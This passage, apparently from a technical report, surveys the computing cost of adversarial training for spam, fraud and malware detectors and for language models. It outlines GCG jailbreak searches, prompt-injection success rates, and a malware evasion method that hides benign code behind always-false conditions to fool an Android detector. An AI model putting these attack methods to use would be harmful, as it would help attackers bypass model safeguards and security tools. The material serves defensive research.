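Both algorithms are certain to converge only because the game meets the strict conditions for a unique equilibrium. In general, nobody knows an efficient way to compute a Nash equilibrium, even for two players. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, note that an efficient method would imply P = PPAD, an equality between two classes of computational problems that few researchers expect to hold. After seven decades of research, there is also no known rule by which players can adapt to each other that is both easy to compute at each step and certain to reach an equilibrium in every game. Biggar and colleagues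 conjecture that none exists unless P = PPAD. A provider therefore can't assume that regular retraining will lead to an equilibrium with spammers, and the repeated game that Dalvi and colleagues ran in 2004 never reached one.

### A cheaper worst case

Robust optimisation can take much less computing. One example is the classifier from *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006), which is the worst-case method from the spam study. It assumes that the attacker will delete the *K* features whose removal hurts the classifier most, with *K* set to 25 in that study.

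A spam message with 200 different words allows more than $10^{31}$ ways to delete 25 of them, but the solver does not have to go through them. Let $c_j$ be the amount that word *j* adds to the message's score. The worst deletion removes the *K* largest positive amounts, and their sum equals

$$\min_{z\ge 0}\Big(Kz+\sum_j \max(0,\,c_j-z)\Big)$$

In the three-word filter with weights 3, 0.5 and 0.5, a spammer who may delete one word can lower the score by up to 3. The formula also gives 3, because its value at $z=0.5$ is 0.5 + 2.5 + 0 + 0 = 3 and no other $z$ gives less.

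The formula replaces the attacker's maximisation with a minimisation, so the solver can search for $z$ and the filter's weights together in a single convex problem, which has no inferior local optima. The problem needs one extra variable $z$ for each spam message and one more for each word in it. A collection of 100,000 spam messages with 200 different words each would need about 20 million extra variables and as many constraints. That is far more than ordinary training needs, but the number grows in proportion to the data instead of with the square of the number of emails.

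### Why Stackelberg games are hard in general

In a Stackelberg game, the learner has to judge every candidate filter by the attacker's best response to it. Training is therefore a bilevel problem, meaning an optimisation problem with another optimisation problem among its constraints.

Limits on the attacker's edits make such problems especially difficult. Suppose an attacker can make 50 different edits, each to any degree between 0 and 1, and the net gain from each edit is proportional to its size. The best choice for each edit is then either 0 or 1, and it switches when the learner's weights cross some threshold. There can be up to $2^{50}$ combinations, about a million billion, and the learner's loss may follow a different formula in each. Brückner and Scheffer cite a 1985 proof that bilevel problems are NP-hard even if every objective and constraint is linear, so no known algorithm solves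 all of them in a time that grows only polynomially with their size. They also say that general-purpose methods work only on small problems and may not reach even a local optimum.

The researchers' own game sets no limits on the attacker's edits in feature space, so the solver only needs one number for each changed email, which is how far it shifts along the filter's weight vector. For 400 emails in 400 coordinates, the solver must find 800 numbers instead of 160,400. Training still took considerably longer than for an ordinary filter. The gap in training time widened as the researchers added training emails, while the advantage in accuracy shrank. The extra computation was therefore least worthwhile for those with the most data, such as large mail providers.

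### A special case that became fast

Progress since then has been greatest for games in which both players have a squared loss. Each training example has a true label $y_i$ and a label $z_i$ that the attacker would like the model to predict. The attacker chooses the changed features $x'_i$ to minimise

$$(w^\top x'_i-z_i)^2+\gamma\lVert x'_i-x_i\rVert^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the price of editing. This problem has an exact solution. If the model would have predicted $s_i=w^\top x_i$ for the original example, its prediction after the attack is

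$$s'_i=\frac{s_i+\alpha z_i}{1+\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\gamma}$$

In one standard test problem, a wine producer manipulates chemical measurements to get a better quality score. If the model would predict 5 from the true measurements, the producer wants an 8, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the model will predict (5 + 0.5 × 8)/(1 + 0.5) = 6 from the manipulated ones. The learner can substitute this formula into its own squared error, which removes the changed examples and leaves only the weights as unknowns. The problem still isn't convex, because $\alpha$ depends on the weights.

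Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding showed in 2020 how to find the global optimum. Their method guesses the lowest error the learner can achieve, checks whether the guess is too high or too low, and halves the remaining range. Each check requires solving a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports tests in which the method solved about 30 such programs per data set. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, this took 7,496 seconds, or just over two hours.

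Wang and colleagues made the guessed error one of the unknowns, so they had to solve only one semidefinite program, which cut the time to 178 seconds. They then rotated the coordinates to split the large matrix constraint into many small ones. This turned the problem into a second-order cone program, a much easier type, which took 0.37 seconds to solve. They report a speed-up of 20,217 times over the 2020 method, but the speed-up is about 9,700 times if the 0.41 seconds needed to compute the rotation are included. On a real data set of 52,397 blog posts with 281 features, their method was about 1,000 times faster than the 2020 method.

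The rotation becomes the main expense as the number of features grows. *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022) removes it with the substitution

$$\tilde w=\frac{2w}{\sqrt{\gamma}\,(1+\alpha)},\qquad \tilde\alpha=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha+1}$$

The new unknowns always satisfy $\lVert\tilde w\rVert^2+\tilde\alpha^2=1$, and the learner's total error becomes

$$\Big\lVert \tfrac{1}{2}\tilde\alpha z+\tfrac{\sqrt{\gamma}}{2}X\tilde w-\big(y-\tfrac{1}{2}z\big)\Big\rVert^2$$

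where the rows of $X$ are the original examples. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, except that the solution must lie on a sphere of radius 1. The time to get within $\epsilon$ of the best value grows roughly as $N/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $N$ is the number of nonzero entries in the data. This suits text, in which most entries are zero.

The newest solver comes from *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It keeps two copies of the unknown vector. One copy minimises the error and ignores the sphere, the other stays on the sphere, and a correction term pulls them together. Each update of the first copy requires solving a system of linear equations with the same matrix, so the solver does the slow part of that work only once. Wei and colleagues timed the three methods on artificial data, using a laptop with 128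 gigabytes of memory. In the sparse data, one entry in 10,000 was nonzero.

| Training data | Cone program (2021) | Sphere reformulation (2022) | Newest solver (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 examples, 10,000 features, dense | 31.1 s | 16.1 s | 16.5 s |
| 15,000 examples, 30,000 features, sparse | 342.5 s | 1.3 s | 0.7 s |
| 90,000 examples, 30,000 features, sparse | 489.8 s | 2.8 s | 9.0 s |

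The newest solver is therefore not always the fastest, and most of the improvement on sparse data came with the 2022 reformulation. The sparse examples had only about three nonzero features each, far fewer than the words in a typical email, so real mail would probably take longer. Even so, computing time is no longer a good reason to reject this particular game, because a company could solve it for tens of thousands of examples in seconds on a laptop.

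The game itself, however, suits security poorly. Squared loss penalises a prediction for being too far on the correct side. If spam has the label +1, a spam message that scores 3 has an error of (3 − 1)² = 4, the same as one that scores −1 and gets through. Training may therefore sacrifice some correct decisions to bring very obvious spam closer to the target score. The attacker's loss has a similar flaw. If the spammer's target is −1, in the model he edits a message that scores −3 to raise its score, even though the filter already lets it through. The hinge and logistic losses avoid these problems, but the fast solvers do not work with them. Wei and colleagues leave other losses and nonlinear models to future work. The real data in these timing studies, which describe wine, blog posts, buildings and insurance, also come from outside security.

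### Detectors for many possible inputs

When a game places no restriction on the form of the detector, a straightforward solver has to choose a detection probability for every possible input. The number of inputs grows exponentially with the number of features. If each feature can take 10 values, 5 features give 100,000 inputs and 10 features give 10 billion.

Petrova and colleagues used two solvers for their detector for stolen data. One divided the range of each feature into steps and assigned a detection probability to each cell of the resulting grid. With three features and 12 steps per feature, it took about 4 minutes. With five features, they had to reduce the grid to 4 steps per feature, and the solver still took 31 minutes. With ten features, it did not finish within 24 hours.

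Their neural network needs no grid. Training alternates between searching for the attacker's best reply to the current network and adjusting the network to detect that reply, with a penalty if the false positive rate exceeds the limit. Training took about three and a half hours with 10 features and just over 14 hours with 20. Even with 3 features, the search for the attacker's best reply took up more than 93% of the time. Petrova and colleagues expect that running this search in parallel would make training much faster. But 20 features is few compared with the hundreds of thousands of words in the spam study.

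Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, found a way to make the size of the training problem independent of the number of possible inputs. Their defender faces several types of attacker and does not know which type will appear. An attacker of type *i* who sends input $v$ gains $a_i(v)$ if it goes undetected and loses $b_i(v)$ if the defender detects it. To keep the attacker's expected gain down to $G_i$, the defender must detect $v$ with a probability of at least $(a_i(v)-G_i)/(a_i(v)+b_i(v))$. More detection than necessary only adds false positives, so the best detection probability is

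$$\pi(v)=\max\Big\{0,\ \max_i\frac{a_i(v)-G_i}{a_i(v)+b_i(v)}\Big\}$$

The whole detector then depends on one number $G_i$ for each type of attacker, however many inputs are possible. Training sets these numbers by weighing the attackers' gains against the harm from false positives on a sample of labelled data. The training problem is a linear program whose size depends on the number of examples in the sample and the number of attacker types. In an artificial game with four types of attacker and 19 yes-or-no features, which allow 524,288 possible inputs, 100 training examples were enough for nearly optimal results.

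Roussillon and Loiseau also applied the method to 284,807 European card transactions from September 2013. They assumed a single type of fraudster who gains the transaction amount if the payment goes through and loses nothing if the bank blocks it. Training took at most 15 minutes on a laptop. If blocking an honest payment cost the bank 0.6% of the amount, the detector flagged a €700 transaction about 90% of the time, limiting the fraudster's expected gain to about €70. If it cost the bank 7.4%, the detector flagged the same transaction only about 10% of the time.

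These results used only one feature, the transaction amount. A conventional fraud detector could also look for patterns typical of fraud in the time of each transaction and the data set's 28 anonymised features. In this game, a feature affects the detection probability only if it changes what an attacker gains or loses. To use the other features, the bank would have to specify how much each combination of values is worth to each type of fraudster. The experiment also replaced the recorded frauds with the game's ideal fraudster, so it did not measure how many real frauds the detector would have caught. The method greatly reduces the computation but requires much more knowledge of the attacker than a bank is likely to have.

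## What does adversarial training of neural networks cost?

The fast solvers for prediction games depend on an exact formula for the attacker's best reply. Neural networks have no such formula, so adversarial training has to search for an attack on each training example every time it uses that example. For images, training with this search takes roughly 5 to 10 times as much computation as usual. For language models, a search over real text can multiply the computation by thousands, although there are substitutes that need less.

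### One batch, step by step

A neural network learns from a small batch of examples at a time. In ordinary training, a forward pass runs the batch through the network's layers and computes the loss. A backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and the algorithm uses this gradient to update them.

Mądry and colleagues insert their gradient attack before each update:

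1. Add a small random change to every example in the batch.
2. Take *K* attack steps along the gradient for the inputs, keeping the total change within the uncertainty set. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass.
3. Run one more forward and backward pass on the attacked examples, and update the parameters.

Their colour photographs came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. They set *K* to 7. Each step changed every colour value by 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the total change to any value could not exceed 8.

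An adversarial update needs *K* + 1 gradient computations instead of the usual one. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore estimate in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that adversarial training takes roughly *K* + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. With *K* = 10, a run that normally takes two days would take about 22.

The true factor is somewhat lower. In an ordinary update, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. An attack step needs no gradients for the parameters, so its backward pass takes about as much as a forward pass. If a forward pass counts as 1, an ordinary update takes 3 and an attack step takes 2. Ten attack steps and an update then take 23, or 7.7 times as much as the update alone. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) count 27, or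 nine times as much, for a common variant that also compares the network's outputs on the original and attacked images. At that rate the two-day run takes 18 days. Measured times fit these estimates. Shafahi and colleagues report 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes with a 7-step attack, a factor of 6.9.

A robust network may also have to be larger, which makes it more expensive. Mądry and colleagues got better results on CIFAR-10 after making the layers ten times as wide, which multiplies the number of weights between two widened layers by about 100. Some of their small networks could learn the task from unattacked images but gave the same answer for every image when trained against the full attack. A security company that needs a small, fast detector might have the same problem.

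### Time and memory

Adversarial training increases training time much more than memory use. The attack steps run one after another, and the computer can discard each step's intermediate results before starting the next, keeping only the current change to each example. For a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, these changes amount to about 390,000 numbers, or 1.6 megabytes.

Adversarial training discards its attacks after each batch, unlike the solvers for the Nash prediction game, so its memory use does not grow with the size of the training set.

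Some variants need more memory. The variant that compares outputs on original and attacked images doubles the effective batch size in the final step. For large language models, memory is a problem even before the attack starts, because the parameters alone can fill a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip on which most neural networks train.

### Getting the attack from the same gradient

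Shafahi and colleagues reduced training time by using each backward pass to update both the network's parameters and the attack. A backward pass that computes gradients for the parameters can also compute the gradient for the input, which is used to update the attack, with little extra computation.

Each pass then supplies only one attack step, which alone would be a weak attack. The algorithm therefore trains on each batch *m* times in a row, improving the attack each time, and divides the number of epochs by *m* so that the total number of updates stays the same as in ordinary training.

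Training on CIFAR-10 with *m* = 8 took 785 minutes, almost exactly as long as ordinary training. The network's robust accuracy (the share of test inputs it classifies correctly under attack) was 46.3%. Training with the 7-step attack took seven times as long and produced a network with 45.5% robust accuracy on the same test.

The method also let a single workstation handle adversarial training on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. An earlier group had used 128 GPUs and a 30-step attack, which took 31 times as much computation as ordinary training. Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 hours on four P100 GPUs. Their network classified 43% of images correctly when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 2.

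Reusing gradients saved training time but lowered accuracy on this harder task. When the attacker could change each value by 4, the network trained with reused gradients reached 31.8% accuracy. One trained with an ordinary 2-step attack reached 36.3% but took 174 hours to train. A larger network almost closed the accuracy gap, but took 2.4 times as long to train as the smaller one.

### A single attack step

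The other way to save time is to set *K* to 1, which only doubles the computation for each pass through the data. Researchers had tried this since 2014 and had largely given up, because the resulting networks resisted one-step attacks but failed against multi-step attacks. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) found that it could work if the attack started from a random point within the permitted range and took a step slightly longer than the limit on the total change.

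They combined this with two techniques from competitions in fast ordinary training. The first raises and then lowers the learning rate (the size of the parameter updates) during training, which reduces the number of passes the network needs. The second does much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which saves time and memory. They ran all the methods on a single RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, and aimed for a robust accuracy of about 45% on CIFAR-10.

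| Training method | Passes through the data | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 7-step attack, original code | 205 | 83 hours |
| Reused gradients, original code | 205 | 11 hours |
| 7-step attack, with the speed-ups | 10 | 17.5 minutes |
| Reused gradients, with the speed-ups | 80 | 17.4 minutes |
| One-step attack, with the speed-ups | 15 | 6.3 minutes |

Most of the improvement came from the general speed-ups and a change of network, which together cut the time for 7-step training from 83 hours to 17.5 minutes, a factor of 284. Switching to a one-step attack cut it by only another factor of 2.8. A company that measured adversarial training with the 2017 code would therefore have greatly overestimated how long it takes.

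On ImageNet, one-step training took 12 hours on four of these cards and matched the 43% reached by reusing gradients. But on CIFAR-10, a longer run with the 7-step attack reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, while the best one-step network reached 46.1%. The extra attack steps do make a network more robust when there is time to run them.

### Sudden collapse

In one-step training, the network's accuracy against multi-step attacks can also drop quickly to zero partway through the run, a failure Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. In their tests, it happened when the attack started from the original image instead of a random point, and also when they doubled the step length to 16.

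A one-step attack is reliable only if the loss rises linearly from the original image to the edge of the permitted range. During training, the network can develop a loss that is low where the single step lands but high at points between there and the original image. The one-step attack then misses these high-loss points, which an attack that takes several smaller steps finds.

Testing on unattacked images does not reveal this failure. The collapsed network that had started from the original images still classified 85% of unattacked images correctly, about as many as the successful one-step networks. A security company could release a detector with the same failure without noticing that it had no protection against evasion, unless the company also tested it with a stronger attack.

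Wong and colleagues suggest periodically running a multi-step attack on a small batch and stopping training when robust accuracy falls. Stopping early partly rescued the two failed set-ups, which reached robust accuracies of 39% and 40%, but the networks had not finished learning and were also less accurate on unattacked images.

The random start was only a partial remedy. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that it delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. According to *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), it does not prevent the collapse when the attacker can make larger changes. Wong and colleagues had thought that the random start helped by making the attacks more varied, but the same 2020 paper found that a 10-step attack modified to test this idea worked as well as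 the standard one. The paper instead attributes the benefit to a shorter average distance between the original and attacked images, because the loss is closer to a straight line over shorter distances.

Other remedies take more time. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes switching to a multi-step attack for a few batches whenever a collapse begins, after which the network recovers. Another method, GradAlign, adds a penalty that keeps the gradient similar at the original and the attacked image. This requires differentiating a gradient, which takes additional time and memory. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022), Niu, Zhang and colleagues halved GradAlign's training time by comparing the network's outputs instead of its gradients. They then found that they could drop the comparison and add random noise to the images instead.

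The problem was still unsolved years later. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several more remedies but says they do not adequately explain why the collapse happens, and *SORA* (2026) still tests new methods for whether they avoid it. Since a 7-step attack took only about three times as long as a one-step attack on the same hardware, a company with a small model has little reason to risk collapse by using the one-step attack.

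### How far more computing can go

A robust accuracy of 45% or 50% would be poor for a security product. Bartoldson and colleagues studied how much computing it would take to do much better. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard test that runs four different attacks on each image, and used the usual limit of 8 on the change in each colour value. The previous record on CIFAR-10 was 71%.

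They trained networks of eight sizes, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used up to 100 million artificial ones from image generators. They then fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to the results:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here $L$ is the loss under attack, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow. The last term, $E$, is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. Better artificial images lower both $B$ and $E$.

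Training took about $7{,}822\,ND$ arithmetic operations, compared with about $6\,ND$ for a language model. The difference comes partly from the attack steps and partly from the fact that image networks apply each weight at many positions in the image.

A designer can use the formula to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger network and more data. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the previous record-holder was too large for its training data, and matched its robustness with 20% less computing. Their best network reached 73.71% robust accuracy, and training it took more than $10^{21}$ operations and 300 million different artificial images. By their estimate, training a language model with 7 billion parameters takes about $4\times10^{22}$ operations, so this classifier of tiny photographs took at least a fortieth as much computing.

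According to the formula, robust accuracy levels off near 90%, which is also about how well people do on these images. Reaching the human level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs of the time. That is nearly a billion times the computing used for the best network, and an extrapolation that far is unreliable. But even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, training would still take three years on the same GPUs.

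People fall short of 100% because the attack sometimes changes what the image shows. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. The team used their answers and GPT-4's to classify 727 of the images as invalid, because the picture had become ambiguous or clearly showed something else. The uncertainty set was too large because it included changes that made the original label wrong. A malware detector would face the same problem if its uncertainty set included changes that turn a malicious program into a harmless one.

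Later papers do not report a way around these limits. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) repeats the estimate of a plateau near 90%. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) still describes robustness on CIFAR-10 as unsolved and cites the view that scaling up existing methods is highly inefficient.

All these results are for photographs to which an attacker may add faint noise. Malware and fraud detectors have different inputs, and their attackers have different options, so we can't tell from these results how much computing a robust detector would need. The results still suggest that a company shouldn't expect to reach near-perfect robustness by buying more GPUs.

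### Why text is harder

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A small step along the gradient turns an image into another valid image, because a slightly different colour is still a colour. But a slightly different embedding of the word "cat" usually doesn't correspond to any token, so an attacker who can only supply text has to replace whole tokens.

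With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token endings to a prompt. One widely used attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), searches for an ending that makes a model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. It uses the gradient to list promising token replacements, runs the model on hundreds of them, keeps the best one and repeats.

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced R2D2, a method that trains a language model against adversarial prompt endings. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) counted 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for each R2D2 attack, while a 7-step attack on an image needs 7 of each. R2D2 saves some computation by not renewing every attack at every update, but its full training run still takes about 166 million passes.

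A developer could shorten the search by training on short endings. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a theoretical result that training on endings of one length also protects against much longer ones, with the protected length growing as the square of the training length. Doubling the training length would therefore quadruple the protected length. The search for each short ending would still have to go through discrete tokens.

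### Attacking the model's internal numbers

Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the search by not requiring the attack to be text. Their method, continuous adversarial training, changes the embeddings directly with 10 gradient steps, as in an attack on an image. Each attack takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes.

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea deeper in the model, to the numbers that one layer passes to the next. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues attacked four evenly spaced layers together with the embeddings. Both groups compared their methods with R2D2 on models with about 7 billion parameters.

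| Study | What was compared with R2D2 | How many times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues | Passes for one attack | 128.5 |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | Passes for the whole training run | about 300 |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | Time for one update on one A100 GPU | 490 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Passes for the whole training run | about 730 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | GPU-hours for the whole training run | about 36 |

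The ratios differ so much partly because they measure different things. An update took 1,567.8 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with continuous training, but R2D2's batches are four times as large, so it took about 120 times as long per example. Counting passes also exaggerates the difference in computing time, because nearly all of R2D2's passes are forward passes, which take less computation than backward passes, and a GPU can test many candidate endings at once. The 36-fold difference in GPU-hours is the most useful figure for a company estimating what it would have to pay.

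Even the less compute-intensive methods take more computing than ordinary training. By Sheshadri and colleagues' count, their combined method took 9 times as many passes through the model as only training it to refuse harmful requests, and R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. Xhonneux and colleagues found that training a small model with one attack step made it about as robust as training with ten, but with a slightly worse balance between robustness and usefulness.

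Memory is also a problem for these models. Updating all the parameters with a common optimiser takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion. A large A100 GPU has 80 gigabytes. Xhonneux and colleagues reduced the memory needed by storing the original parameters as 4-bit numbers and training only small additional matrices. These techniques save memory in any further training of a language model, with or without attacks.

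### Does the cheaper training stop real attacks?

A real attacker has to write text, so protection against changed embeddings is useful only if it also works against text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it did for three kinds, although one of these still often succeeded against two of their five models.

*MixAT* (2025) used a stricter test of these methods, counting an attacker as successful on a harmful request if any one of several attacks worked. On the Zephyr-7B model, attackers succeeded on about 70% of requests after continuous training and on between 52.5% and 97.5% after latent training. Despite the computation R2D2 requires, attackers succeeded on 77.5% of requests after it was used. The R2D2-trained model blocked every GCG attack, the kind used in its training, but 65% of attacks that rephrased the request persuasively succeeded.

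MixAT rewrites each harmful request with ready-made persuasion strategies, which takes little computation, and then changes the embeddings of the rewritten text. This lowered the figure to 15% with about the same training time as the continuous methods. Adding GCG attacks to the training lowered it to 7.5% but took eight times as much computation, which the researchers considered too much for practical use.

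The shortcut has worked less well against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that a language model reads for its user. *SecPO* (2026) tried six versions of continuous training on a model with 8 billion parameters. Between 2.2% and 7.0% of injections succeeded, depending on the version, compared with 1.8% after ordinary training on a fixed set of written attacks. The researchers therefore went back to searching for attacks in real text during training. After about 30 training steps, the search rarely found an injection that worked, so this computationally heavy search may not have to run for long.

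### How much of the cost objection remains

For small models, the cost of a single training run is no longer a strong objection to adversarial training. The best recent comparison comes from models that score text, for example by how well it answers a search query, which is close to what a spam filter does. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained such models against four kinds of attack at once. A model built on BERT-base, with about 110 million parameters, took 20 hours on one H100 GPU, and a model with 600 million parameters took 40 hours on four. At $3 per GPU-hour, these runs would cost $60 and $480.

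The objection is stronger when a company has to train often. Suppose a mail provider retrains its filter every night. If ordinary training takes one hour, training with a 10-step attack takes 8 to 11 hours and may just fit overnight. If ordinary training takes six hours, adversarial training takes about two days or more, and the filter would always be out of date. The provider could use more GPUs, run fewer attack steps, or train adversarially once a week and make ordinary updates in between, although those updates might undo some of the robustness.

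Development also takes many training runs besides the final one. Xhonneux and colleagues used at least 1,904 GPU-hours for all their experiments, although one of their training runs would take less than an hour at the speed they report. Strong tests add to the computing time. In the study of text-scoring models, one model with 3 billion parameters took 36 GPU-hours to train and about 24 hours on an H100 to test.

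These figures are also for attacks that can follow the gradient or swap tokens. Malware has to keep working after each change, and building and checking a working program for every attack could be as slow as the search over text, or slower. A detector with few parameters can therefore still be slow to train if the attacks it trains on are slow to generate.

For large language models, the compute needed for adversarial training depends on the stage at which developers introduce the attacks. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which the model learns from a large amount of text, would take about 74,000 GPU-hours for a model with 7 billion parameters, assuming $4\times10^{22}$ operations and a GPU that sustains $1.5\times10^{14}$ operations a second. Most developers could not supply 8 to 11 times that much compute. But they would use R2D2 and its less compute-intensive successors only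 after pretraining, when adjusting the finished model. According to *MixAT*, R2D2 takes over 100 GPU-hours for a model of this size, and Sheshadri and colleagues needed less than 100. That is under 0.2% of the GPU-hours needed for pretraining.

The cost constrains university groups much more than large developers. Xhonneux and colleagues could not afford to test their method on 70-billion-parameter models, and the largest model in the *MixAT* experiments had 32 billion parameters. A company that can pretrain a 70-billion-parameter model can also pay for a search over text afterward, even if the search takes ten times as long as it does for a 7-billion-parameter model.

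## Why are these methods hard to build into a security product?

A security company cannot take adversarial training code written for images and run it on malware. That code generates attacks by changing the numbers a model takes as input, and many changes to a malware detector's input do not correspond to a program that would run. The company has to work out what an attacker could change and generate attacks within those limits. It must then choose settings without knowing what future attacks will look like, and repeat much of this work whenever the detector changes.

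### From a list of numbers back to a working program

DREBIN, a research detector for Android malware, shows the problem. It describes each app by yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests a certain permission or contains a certain web address. Its classifier is a linear SVM, which adds up one weight per feature. An attacker who knows the weights can see which features to switch on or off. But malware that makes money by sending text messages to premium numbers stops working without permission to send them. Switching on a feature typical of harmless apps is also difficult, because the attacker has to add code that produces the feature without breaking the app.

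*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes the step from an app $z$ to its features $x$ as a function, $\varphi(z)=x$. For software, this function usually has no inverse, because many programs share the same features and some combinations of features belong to no program. The function also has no gradient, so the attacker cannot use the gradient of the detector's score to work out how to change the program's code.

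Adding code also tends to change features the attacker did not mean to change. A call to a system function needs valid parameters and may depend on other parts of the program it came from. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unintended changes side-effect features. If $\delta$ is the intended change and $\eta$ the side effects, the edited app has the features $x+\delta+\eta$. Suppose the intended feature lowers the malware score by 1, but its code also adds two features that raise the score by 0.3 each. The edit then lowers the score by only 0.4. The side effects can differ from app to app, so an attacker generally can't calculate them exactly in advance.

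A problem-space attack on such a detector is therefore a search for a sequence of edits $T$ that makes the malware score $h$ as low as possible:

$$\min_{T}\ h\big(\varphi(T(z))\big)$$

Pierazzi and colleagues place four constraints on the search:

1. **Available transformations.** The attacker must be able to make the edits automatically. In their Android attack, the only permitted edit is adding code.
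2. **Preserved semantics.** The edited app must still do what the attacker wants. Automated tests have to check this, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike.
3. **Plausibility.** The app must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
4. **Robustness to preprocessing.** The edits must survive whatever happens before the classifier sees the app, such as the removal of code that never runs.

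A problem-space attack can provably succeed only if a feature-space attack within the corresponding limits also succeeds. The reverse holds if the attacker can set every feature to any permitted value without changing the others. Someone attacking an image classifier can do this because each pixel can change independently, but malware authors generally can't.

Pierazzi and colleagues then built an attack that meets all four constraints. Their program first collects pieces of working code from harmless apps, up to five for each of the 500 features that most strongly suggest a harmless app. It then inserts some of these pieces into the malware behind a condition that is always false. The new code never runs, but the detector still counts its features, and analysis tools have great difficulty proving that the condition is always false. The program rejects any piece of code that would add more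 than one permission or a permission that Android classes as dangerous. Finally, it installs and starts the edited app on a simulated phone.

The attack evaded DREBIN with every malicious app that the program managed to edit. Editing an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. That is fast enough for a criminal, who needs only one working version of each app, but very slow for adversarial training.

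### Building the attack into training

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) put the time for a realistic attack on an Android app at more than 200 seconds, compared with 0.002 to 0.09 seconds for feature-space attacks. To make training on realistic attacks possible, they first worked out which features each available edit would change, then applied those changes directly to the feature vectors. This cut the time to about one second per attack, but one pass through the training data could still take 15 hours. At 200 seconds per attack, it would take about four months. The shortcut also skips building the edited apps, so they cannot be run in an emulator during training to check that they still start.

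Before a company can use these methods, somebody has to write the attack. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports that realistic attacks existed in only a few fields, and that the code was public in even fewer. Developing a new attack takes extensive experimentation. For network traffic, an expert has to write rules such as "total bytes equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection". For malware, the company has to run the attack in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, because the edited files could infect its computers.

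Commercial detectors add further complications. In *How to train your antivirus*, Cortellazzi, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2024) tried to harden a type of model that a well-known antivirus company uses. The model classifies programs from reports of what they do when they run, so even a correct edit to a file affects the classification only by changing that behaviour. They found that adversarial training was "not applicable out of the box", so they used reinforcement learning to train an attacking program, by trial and error, to edit the malware itself.

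### Are unrealistic attacks good enough for training?

A company could avoid most of this work if training on fast, unrealistic attacks also protected against realistic ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this on three tasks. They trained one version of each model without attacks, one on an unrealistic attack and one on a realistic attack, then measured how often each version still classified inputs correctly under the realistic attack.

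For text, the unrealistic attack changed single characters, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy", while the realistic one replaced words with synonyms. A proofreading program caught 87.4% of the successful character attacks but only 7.3% of the synonym attacks. For recognising traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, the unrealistic attack was the standard gradient attack, and the realistic one followed the rules of network traffic. For Windows malware, the realistic attack edited the files and ran them in a sandbox to check that they still worked.

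| Task | Trained without attacks | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Rbot) | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
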